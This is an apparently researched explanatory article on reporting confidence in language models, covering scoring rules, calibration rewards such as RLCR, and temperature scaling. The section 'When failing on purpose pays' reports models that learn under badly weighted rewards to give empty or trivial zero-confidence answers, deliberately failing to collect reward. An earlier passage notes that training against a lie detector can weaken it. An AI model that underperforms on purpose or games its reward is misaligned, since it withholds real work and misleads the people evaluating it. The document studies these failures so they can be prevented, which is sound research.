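A reader can sometimes do better by promising not to make full use of the reports. Ball (2024), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, uses credit scores to show why. Lenders look at the share of available credit a person uses, but people can lower this share by spreading their spending over several cards, without becoming less likely to default.

If all borrowers are equally good at improving the figure, the lender can subtract the effect. If some are better at it than others, the lender can't tell a careful borrower from one who is good at improving the figure. The lender could discourage the practice by giving the figure less weight. But borrowers would then distort it less, so it would become more informative, and the lender would want to give it more weight again. The lender can keep the weight low only by committing to it in advance.

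Suppose that in the single-feature version of Ball's model, the borrower's quality has a variance of 1, the undistorted figure is quality plus noise with a variance of 1, and the ability to distort the figure has a standard deviation of 3. Without distortion, the best weight on the figure is 1/2 and the average squared error is 0.5. With distortion and no commitment, the weight falls to 1/3 and the error rises to 0.667. A lender who commits to a weight of 0.29 lowers the error to 0.652, which recovers less than a tenth of the accuracy lost to distortion.

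A lender who can't make such a promise may still benefit if someone else controls the information. Ball considers a scoring company that commits to a formula and shows the lender only the final score. The best formula generally gives too little weight to some features, to discourage distortion, and too much to others, so that the score is right on average. A lender who saw the separate features would want to weight them differently, but one who sees only the score can do no better than follow it. This method needs at least two features, because a score based on one would reveal that feature.

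The same logic applies to the forecaster with the decoded bonus. The table shows what happens if the reader keeps subtracting 0.2 from lower reports but commits to different readings of a report of 1.

| Reading of a report of 1 | Lowest belief in the pool | True average in the pool | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.0027 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.0024 |
| 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.0028 |
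| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.0093 |

The reading is correct on average only in the third row, but the reader does about 16% better by committing to read a 1 as 0.82. Once the reports are in, the reader will want to read a 1 as 0.86 instead. If forecasters expect the reader to switch, the pool will grow and the advantage will disappear.

There is some evidence that this kind of commitment works in practice. Ball cites a field experiment in which Björkegren and others estimated a similar model and used it to design a decision rule. The rule performed better than one trained without considering manipulation.

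### Models that don't plan

The reporters in these models choose their reports strategically, but the same results can arise without anyone working out the equilibrium. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the reporter and the reader approach the equilibrium if they keep adjusting to each other's latest behavior, whether the reader starts by taking every report at face value or by ignoring them all.

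Training can do the sender's part of this adjustment, even if the sender is a language model that doesn't know a decoder exists. If a developer rewards the model according to the decoded value of its reports, training makes higher-reward outputs more frequent.

Suppose people rate a model's answers after seeing its corrected confidence, and prefer confident answers. The developer trains the model on these ratings and a quadratic score, and the combined reward happens to match the example with the decoded bonus. When the model's belief is 0.7, saying 90% earns more than saying 95%, so training that only nudged the number up or down would leave it at 90%. But language models produce their answers partly at random. Saying 100% earns slightly more on average than saying 90%, so training can make answers of 100% more common, but only if the model sometimes gives them in such cases.

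The concern arises only if the decoded value affects training or the choice of which model to keep. If a developer fits a correction after a model's training ends, the correction can't change the model's reports. A user who privately reads "95%" as 85% doesn't change them either, unless the user's ratings go into later training. But if a developer uses the corrected confidence as a reward, or rewards a model for passing a lie detector, the correction or detector may not work as well on the new model as it did on the old one. The developer would have to measure the report function again after training.

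## Rewarding language models for calibrated confidence

Developers often train language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each question, and each attempt scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. This kind of reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but it doesn't reward them for admitting ignorance or stating their confidence accurately.

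### Why scoring only accuracy favors guessing

Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If its best answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever an answer has any chance of being right. If the model must also state its confidence, it earns the same whether it says 10% or 100%, so it has no incentive to report its confidence honestly.

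Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models keep making things up, an argument they first published in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In their account, the errors begin when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know, but developers compare models on benchmarks that mostly count right answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

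Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p, the model's probability of being correct, is above t. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile when p is above 50%, a penalty of 3 when it is above 75%, and a penalty of 9 when it is above 90%.

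Kalai and colleagues then asked whether this scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They tested it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When only accuracy counted and the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. But without the safeguard, all four models answered too often even when told the penalty was 3 or 9. Their scores were negative, so they would have done better by declining every question.

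A penalty reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold. To learn more, a user needs the model to output a number and the reward to depend on that number.

### Adding a quadratic penalty to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. After reasoning about a question, the model gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

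If the answer is right: 1 − (1 − q)²

If the answer is wrong: −q²

This is the usual point for a right answer plus Brier's quadratic score. For any given answer, the best q is therefore the chance p that the answer is right. The danger lies in the choice of answer, because a model could get a perfect quadratic score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. But an honest attempt earns, on average,

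p − p(1 − p) = p²

whereas a deliberate error earns 0. Trying is always better than failing on purpose, and the answer most likely to be right earns the most. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often appropriate. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 63.0% after accuracy-only training and 62.1% after RLCR. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 after accuracy-only training and 0.03 after RLCR. In a separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no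 change in accuracy.

The comparison slightly favors RLCR, because the researchers asked the accuracy-only model to state its confidence only after training. Asking that model to discuss its doubts first lowered its error only to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the discussion, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The improvement varies between models, though. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

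The researchers also tried estimating confidence afterward instead of changing the reward. They trained a second 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier, to read the accuracy-only model's solutions and predict whether each answer was right. On HotpotQA, the classifier's calibration error was 0.07, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.03. On mathematics, both had an error of 0.10, but when given a right and a wrong answer, the classifier assigned more confidence to the right one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. RLCR also reached 78% when the model first learned from 500 examples of careful analysis. On familiar kinds of questions, neither approach is clearly better, though the classifier requires running two large models.

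The classifier succeeded because it had access to the solutions. A correction based only on the stated confidence would have failed, because the accuracy-only model gave nearly all its HotpotQA answers a confidence between 90 and 100%, and these numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Damani and colleagues also trained classifiers on the RLCR model's solutions, with the stated confidences removed. Large classifiers did about equally well with either model's solutions, while smaller ones did better with the RLCR model's, which included its discussion of doubts. This suggests that accuracy-only training hadn't destroyed the evidence about which answers were doubtful, and that RLCR's main effect was to put that evidence into the report. It doesn't show that the accuracy-only model was withholding a more accurate belief.

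### When failing on purpose pays

RLCR's guarantee depends on giving the quadratic term the right weight. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general condition. A right answer with a stated confidence of c earns f(c), and a wrong one earns g(c). For smooth rewards, they proved that a model gains nothing by misstating its confidence or failing on purpose exactly when three conditions hold:

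- f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every confidence between 0 and 1.
- This shared ratio is never positive.
- As the confidence approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition comes from requiring that the expected reward, p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c), have zero slope at c = p. The second means that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. Together, the two conditions make the reward proper.

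The last condition removes any incentive to fail deliberately. Under a proper reward, the average reward for an honest attempt follows the convex curve described earlier, whose slope here is f(p) − g(p). If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, it does so at every confidence, because f never falls and g never rises. The curve then never slopes downward, so the model can't raise its average reward by making its answer less likely to be right.

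The quadratic score alone fails this test. Its curve, −p(1 − p), has the same height at 0 and 1, so an answer that is certain to be wrong scores as well as one that is certain to be right, and better than an uncertain one. Adding 1 point for a right answer raises the right-hand end of the curve just enough to remove the downward slope.

Doubling the quadratic term brings the slope back. A right answer now earns 1 − 2(1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −2c². Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right and says so. It earns 0.02 if it is right and −0.18 if it is wrong, so on average it earns

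0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × (−0.18) = −0.12

If the model answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, it earns 0. An honest attempt with a chance p of being correct earns p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. The model therefore earns more by giving up on every question it would probably get wrong.

Tan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with different rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on the easiest and hardest groups of questions in HotpotQA-Modified, a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed. Under all five rewards, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

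| Reward | Average for an honest attempt with a 30% chance | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus quadratic (RLCR) | 0.09 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus doubled quadratic | −0.12 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | −0.31 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Quadratic only | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets with the quadratic score alone. Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse when they further trained a model this way after it had already learned to answer well. It began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so it was perfectly calibrated but its answers were useless.

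The doubled term did the most damage on hard questions, as the theory predicts. A developer could easily miss this, because average accuracy may keep rising during training even as the model stops attempting the hardest questions.

A bad incentive doesn't always produce the behavior it rewards, however. The doubled term wiped out the same model's accuracy on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, but hardly changed it on another set, BigMath, even for hard problems that the model got right only about a third of the time. Damani and colleagues found that the logarithmic reward made a model give up completely in a simple guessing game, but a model trained with it on HotpotQA reached 59.5% accuracy, only slightly below RLCR's. Tan and colleagues leave the reason open, but it may be that training can reinforce giving up only if the model sometimes tries it.

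Passing the test also doesn't guarantee good accuracy. The theorem describes what the model has an incentive to do, but not whether it will learn to do it in training. One reward that satisfies all the conditions gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. On the easier DeepMath problems, it led to an accuracy of 33%, compared with 53% for a reward based on correctness alone.

Whether giving up is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a penalty of 1, a model *should* decline to answer when its chance of being right is below 50%. Tan and colleagues show how the two approaches fit together. Suppose a computer draws a threshold t at random after the model states its confidence. If the confidence is above t, the answer counts, earning 1 if it is right and losing t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. Otherwise the model earns 0. The model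 does best by stating its true chance of being right, because its answer then counts exactly when its expected score is positive.

Averaging over the possible thresholds gives a reward that depends only on the confidence c and on whether the answer is right. If the threshold t has density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones, the average is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average is the reward that did poorly on DeepMath.

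The choice of thresholds also affects how heavily the reward penalizes different mistakes. Emphasizing high thresholds penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, and emphasizing low ones can do the reverse. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models, although an honest report was the best one under all of the rewards. A proper reward can therefore still influence whether an imperfectly trained model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

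### Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR barely reduced accuracy, but other researchers have found larger losses. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. The model got 59.5% of similar problems right after training that rewarded only accuracy, and 52.1% after RLCR.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, attribute such losses to a conflict during training. Confident attempts are right more often than doubtful ones, so making right attempts more common tends to make confident ones more common too. If the model is already overconfident, this pushes its confidence in the wrong direction. RLCR's guarantee could still hold, since it concerns the best possible behavior and not the path that training takes. But the paper's calculation treats accuracy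 as fixed, and raising accuracy narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy. The argument therefore doesn't prove that accuracy and calibration must conflict.

Their solution rewards the model's reasoning and answer only for correctness, and its stated confidence only for calibration. This removes the incentive to fail on purpose, because the reasoning and answer can't earn a calibration bonus when the answer is wrong.

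They also give the confidence a steadier target. The result of a single attempt is little evidence of whether 70% was a sensible confidence. The model already makes several attempts at each question, so training also compares its confidence with the share of attempts that were right. This matters because their penalty is the absolute gap between confidence and target, not the squared gap. If the target were a single outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to report 100%. The share of correct attempts in a large group will be close to 70%, so the best report will be too.

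The group target, however, is the same for every attempt at a question. If half the attempts are right, the target is 50% for all of them, right or wrong. The model therefore learns how hard the question is but not which attempt to trust, so Ma and colleagues also use each attempt's own result.

Qwen3-8B was trained this way and tested on five sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy matched that of accuracy-only training and was 4.3% higher than RLCR's. Its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

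Separating the rewards doesn't always work better. Damani and colleagues applied the quadratic score only to the discussion of doubts and the stated confidence. Accuracy held up, but the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and the confidences were barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But Damani and colleagues began calibration training only after accuracy training had finished, whereas Ma and colleagues did both at once.

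Lee and Lee added penalties to the combined reward, based on a second confidence that the model states in its reasoning. The model loses reward for any gap between the two confidences if its answer is right, and for having been confident during its reasoning if its answer is wrong. With the Llama model, this recovered more than half of the accuracy that RLCR had lost.

The extra terms mean that the reward is no longer proper. If both had a weight of 1, the best confidence for an answer with a chance p of being right would be

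p/(1 + p(1 − p))

so a model with a 50% chance would do best to say 40%. Shading every report downward might help by offsetting overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. But it can't fully explain the results. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the model would do best to state zero confidence in its reasoning and the true chance for its answer, so it would have no reason to shade. Yet in tests with Qwen2.5-7B, that version had a calibration error of 0.15 on new kinds of tasks, compared with 0.16 for the full method and 0.20 for RLCR. Having to assess its reasoning may itself have helped the model.

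A single confidence score also doesn't show how much probability the model assigns to other answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, their model might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases, three diagnoses from this model included an average of 0.77 correct ones, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by an RLCR model. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model.

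### How well the calibration carries over to new tasks

A model that is calibrated only on questions like those in its training is of limited use, since users ask other kinds of questions too. The table shows average calibration errors on familiar and new tasks. Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures from Lee and Lee are for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA training: familiar / new | Damani and colleagues, mathematics training: familiar / new | Lee and Lee, mathematics training: familiar / new |
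|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only training | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.48 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.10 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | not tested | not tested | 0.15 / 0.17 |

RLCR beat the classifier on new tasks in all three comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. (Damani and colleagues also trained a classifier with a quadratic loss, which had an error of 0.27 on new tasks after mathematics training and 0.33 after HotpotQA training.) RLCR's confidences were also more informative on new tasks after HotpotQA training, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the classifier in the table. Training the model to state its own confidence seems to carry over to new tasks better than fitting a second model to estimate whether its answers are right, but an average gap of around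 20 percentage points is still large.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of easy multiple-choice questions, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model got 91% right but had a calibration error of 0.30. Only 9% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, it got 12% right and had an error of 0.34. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of that, so the model was mostly overconfident. It appears to have learned a range of confidences that suited HotpotQA and used much the same range for far easier or harder questions.

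The other methods have this problem too, and can have a low error by luck. The accuracy-only model had an error of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because its confidence was almost always near 100%, which is about right when 91% of answers are correct. On SimpleQA, the same high confidence gave it an error of 0.88. The classifier with a quadratic loss had an error of 0.06 on SimpleQA, far better than RLCR. But its error was 0.42 on CommonsenseQA, where it must have been badly underconfident, and 0.37 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions on which RLCR's error was 0.06.

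Damani and colleagues also checked whether the RLCR model's confidences were consistent with one another. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. On HotpotQA the total was usually close to 100%. On new tasks it was often higher, though less so than for the accuracy-only model.

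All of these training experiments used open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, and most trained on only one kind of question at a time. Calibration might transfer better to new tasks with larger models or more varied training. If a model's confidence scores on a new task still rank its answers sensibly but are too high or too low overall, a user who has some marked answers from that task can adjust the scores without retraining the model.

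## Rescaling a language model's probabilities after training

The most common adjustment of this kind is *temperature scaling*. It usually adjusts the probabilities a model computes for its possible answers, not confidence expressed in words. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

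Suppose a model has to answer a question with A or B. It first computes a raw score for each option, say 2 for A and 0 for B. Turning these scores into probabilities then takes three steps, of which temperature scaling adds the first:

1. Divide each score by the temperature, T. With T = 2, the scores become 1 and 0.
2. Raise the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 2.72 and 1.
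3. Divide each result by their total, which gives 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B.

Without the first step, A would have a probability of 0.88. A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and they approach equality as T grows. A temperature below 1 moves them further apart, and the top option's probability approaches 1 as T falls toward 0.

Someone who has the probabilities but not the raw scores can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. With two options, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. When T is 2, the odds of 7.39 to 1 that correspond to the probability of 0.88 become 2.72 to 1.

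A developer chooses T by finding the temperature that gives the model's probabilities the best average logarithmic score on a set of questions with known answers. This usually takes little data because there is only one number to fit. But Mattei and Loureiro warn that the model may happen to get every question in a very small set right. The best temperature is then 0, which would make the model certain of everything.

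Programmers use the same calculation to make a chatbot's text more or less varied, but they usually choose that temperature by hand.

### When one temperature can undo the training

Fitting a temperature to known answers doesn't normally reveal a model's belief. In one special case, though, rescaling by a temperature exactly inverts the report function.

Take the belief to be the base model's probability for an answer, and the report to be the post-trained model's probability. This is a reasonable choice because a base model learns to predict text under the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. Post-training then uses a different reward, such as an estimate of how highly people would rate the answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most training on human ratings also penalizes the model for drifting away from the version it started as.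 (That version has usually had some fine-tuning already, which the derivation ignores.)

Write p(y) for the base model's probability of answer y, q(y) for the trained model's probability, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximize the sum, over all possible answers, of

q(y) × [r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y))]

Now define w(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the total of w(y) over all answers. The sum then equals

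β log Z − β × (the sum of q(y) log[q(y)/(w(y)/Z)])

The trained model can't affect the first term. The sum in the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, which is zero when q(y) = w(y)/Z and positive otherwise. The best trained model is therefore

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the original model toward high-reward answers.

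Suppose the reward favors text that the base model already finds likely, so that r(y) = a × log p(y) for some positive number a. Then exp(r(y)/β) is p(y) to the power a/β, and

q(y) is proportional to p(y)^k, where k = 1 + a/β

Training has raised the base model's probabilities to a power k and rescaled them to sum to 1. Temperature scaling with T = k raises the resulting probabilities to the power 1/k and rescales them again, which restores the original probabilities.

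For example, suppose k = 2.5 and the base model gives one of two options a probability of 0.70. Training raises the odds of that option from 2.33 (7 to 3) to 8.32, a probability of 0.89. A temperature of 2.5 brings the probability back to 0.70.

| Base model's probability | After training with k = 2.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.996 |
| 0.99 | 0.99999 |

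Different beliefs always lead to different reports here, but many of those reports are nearly identical. If the trained model's probabilities are rounded to two decimals, every belief above about 0.89 is reported as 1.00. Anyone who can see the raw scores can still easily tell such beliefs apart, because the gap between the two options' scores is about 5.5 for a belief of 0.90 and 11.5 for a belief of 0.99.

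A weaker penalty makes the power larger. In this example, cutting β to a tenth of its value raises k from 2.5 to 16, and a belief of 0.60 becomes 0.998. As the penalty vanishes, only the top answer remains, so beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to a report of 1 and no temperature can separate them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the general result that, without a penalty, the optimal model always gives the answer with the highest reward.

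A reward could favor likely text simply because people tend to prefer answers to which the base model already gives high probability. In the standard setup, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. With β = 1, the trained model's odds are the base model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the base model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.70 and 70% of raters prefer that answer, the trained model gives it 0.84. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this as a bias, because the trained model matches the raters' preferences only where the base model gives both answers equal probability.

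### Answers longer than one word

The formula applies to whole answers, but software applies a temperature to one word (or piece of a word) at a time. This makes no difference if the answer is a single letter, but it can matter a lot for longer answers.

Suppose the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 40% and "No" 60%, with the 60% split evenly over ten wordings at 6% each. Training that raises each complete answer's probability to the power 2.5, then renormalizes, favors the most likely wording, so "Yes" ends up with 92%. Applying a temperature of 2.5 to the first word lowers this to 73%, still far above the original 40%. Recovering the 40% requires rescaling the probability of each complete answer and then adding up the ten versions of "No".

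In this example, training also changed which answer comes first, even though the reward only favored what was already likely under the base model. A reader who looks only at the first word would conclude that the model's beliefs had changed.

### Why other rewards are harder to undo

Real rewards also favor things that have nothing to do with how likely the text was. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the people whose ratings developers use for training were biased against expressions of uncertainty. For a general reward, the inverse is

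p(y) is proportional to q(y) × exp(−r(y)/β)

so working back to the base model's probabilities requires knowing r(y)/β, at least up to a constant that is the same for every answer.

Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.70, but the reward favors B by enough to divide the odds of A by 7. The odds fall from 2.33 to 0.33, so the trained model gives A only 0.25. Raising the temperature moves this probability toward 0.50 and lowering the temperature moves it toward 0, so no temperature restores 0.70. Someone who knows the reward can multiply the odds by 7 and recover the original probability exactly, but someone who doesn't can't rule out that the base model also gave A 0.25 and the reward treated both answers alike. The homeowner's report of a 25% chance of fire had the same problem, because a stake in the event had multiplied the odds by an unknown amount.

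*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that the reward can also be worked out by comparing the trained model with the base model, since it equals β × log(q(y)/p(y)) up to a constant. But anyone who can make that comparison already has the base model's probabilities and doesn't need to infer them.

### An early success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) suggested that adjusting a single temperature might be enough to correct a model's calibration after further training. The paper studied Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In a quick extra experiment, a model trained further on human ratings looked very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different sets of questions.

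If the power law holds, the same temperature should work on every set, so this result fits it well. But the result doesn't prove the law, because probabilities can be well calibrated on average without matching the base model's on each question. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case. It applied temperature scaling to the confidence a model stated after reinforcement learning, and the best temperature on a set of medical questions was about 47.9. That temperature turns a stated confidence of 99% into about 52%, which removes nearly all of the confidence the model expressed. However, the model wrote this confidence as a number in its answer, while the power law describes the probabilities of the answers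 themselves, which have often remained easier to correct.

### Using the base model instead of known answers

Base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions, so researchers have tried using them to correct those versions without answers marked right or wrong. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, give both models the same multiple-choice questions and look for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

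Doing this on every question makes the trained model underconfident. If the base model prefers A and the trained model prefers B, no temperature can make them agree. When the base model gives B less than an equal share of the probability, the closest match on that question is an infinite temperature, which makes all options equally likely. The base model's low confidence in B is also a poor guide to whether B is right, because post-training usually improves accuracy.

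Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. For Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, this lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) across 57 subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%. Fitting the temperature to known answers gave 9.7%, but few such answers were available for each subject.

They also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after each stage of its post-training, using questions from medical entrance exams:

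| Training so far | ECE before correction | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| Then learning from preferences between answers | 25.1% | 5.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 25.2% | 6.0% |

Preference training caused most of the additional miscalibration, but rescaling the final model's probabilities with a single temperature could still correct most of it. This is encouraging given Kadavath and colleagues' warning, although leading companies train their models much more heavily than this.

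The method even worked with an unrelated base model. Luo and colleagues lowered the error of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0% by fitting its temperature to the base version of Gemma-3-12B. This is useful because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's own base model. It also shows that the method can work without recovering the base model's beliefs about a particular question, which can't be inferred from Gemma's probabilities. Those probabilities apparently give a good enough idea of how confident a model should be on similar questions.

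Leaving out the disagreements discards a lot of data. In *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the two versions of a typical model disagreed on 29% of the medical questions and 47% of a set of mathematics problems. Adding back about half of the disagreements improved calibration, but adding all of them made it worse again. Weighting each disagreement worked better. The weight was higher if the base model and several other base models also gave the trained model's answer a fairly high probability. Across 12 models, the weighting lowered the average error on the medical questions from 6.65 to 5.07 percentage points.

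Some evidence suggests that post-training distorts probabilities differently depending on whether the pre-trained and post-trained models agree on an answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared the two models at each stage of their internal processing. When the final answers agreed, the processing was similar throughout, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. When the answers differed, the processing diverged sharply partway through. The first pattern is roughly what the power law would produce, and a temperature can correct it. The second looks more like the effect of a reward that favors a different answer.

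### Letting the base model score the answer

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, avoid fitting a temperature at all. The trained model writes an answer, and the base model then reads the question and the answer. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to each successive piece of the answer. (A cheaper version estimates these probabilities from the trained model's internal activations.)

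The table shows the ECE for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of questions. All but MMLU, which is multiple-choice, require short written answers.

| Questions | Trained model's own probabilities | Base model's scores | Temperature fitted to known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
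| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, the base model does almost as well as a temperature fitted to known answers. On the other three datasets, the base model removes about half of the error, and the fitted temperature does much better.

Averaging probabilities over the pieces of an answer may be part of the problem. Suppose the base model gives the first half of a name a probability of 0.2, and the second half is certain given the first. The average is 0.6, but the probability of the whole name is 0.2. Base models may also be less reliable on written answers than on multiple-choice questions. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that base models' confidence was poorly calibrated when judged by the meaning of their answers, and that fitting a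 temperature helped.

Larger models gave better results. On TriviaQA, the error in the base model's scores was 0.112 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.044 for the 72-billion-parameter version. But the method requires access to the base model, so outsiders can't use it on most of the leading companies' models.

### What a single temperature leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by the same positive number, which never changes their order, so the top answer stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the scores with this property. Calibrating a model this way therefore can't make it less accurate, but it also can't correct a wrong answer.

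*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested rescaling on language models that decide whether content is harmful. All the general-purpose models were overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Rescaling reduced their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6 and did not change their rates of false alarms and missed cases.

As with any pooled report, rescaling also can't separate good answers from bad ones that have the same confidence when there are only two options, so it doesn't help people decide which of those answers to check. (With more options, a temperature can shift the order slightly, because it also takes into account how the remaining probability is spread. An even split between two options stays at 0.50 each at any temperature. But if one option has 0.55 and three others have 0.15 each, a temperature of 2 lowers the 0.55 to 0.39.)

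### Why the temperature changes with the task

Recent results don't support the idea that one temperature works for every task, as it would if post-training only raised well-calibrated probabilities to a fixed power. Jin, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, 2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They fitted one temperature on similar questions and another on a general set of instructions and answers.

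| Model | ECE uncorrected | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

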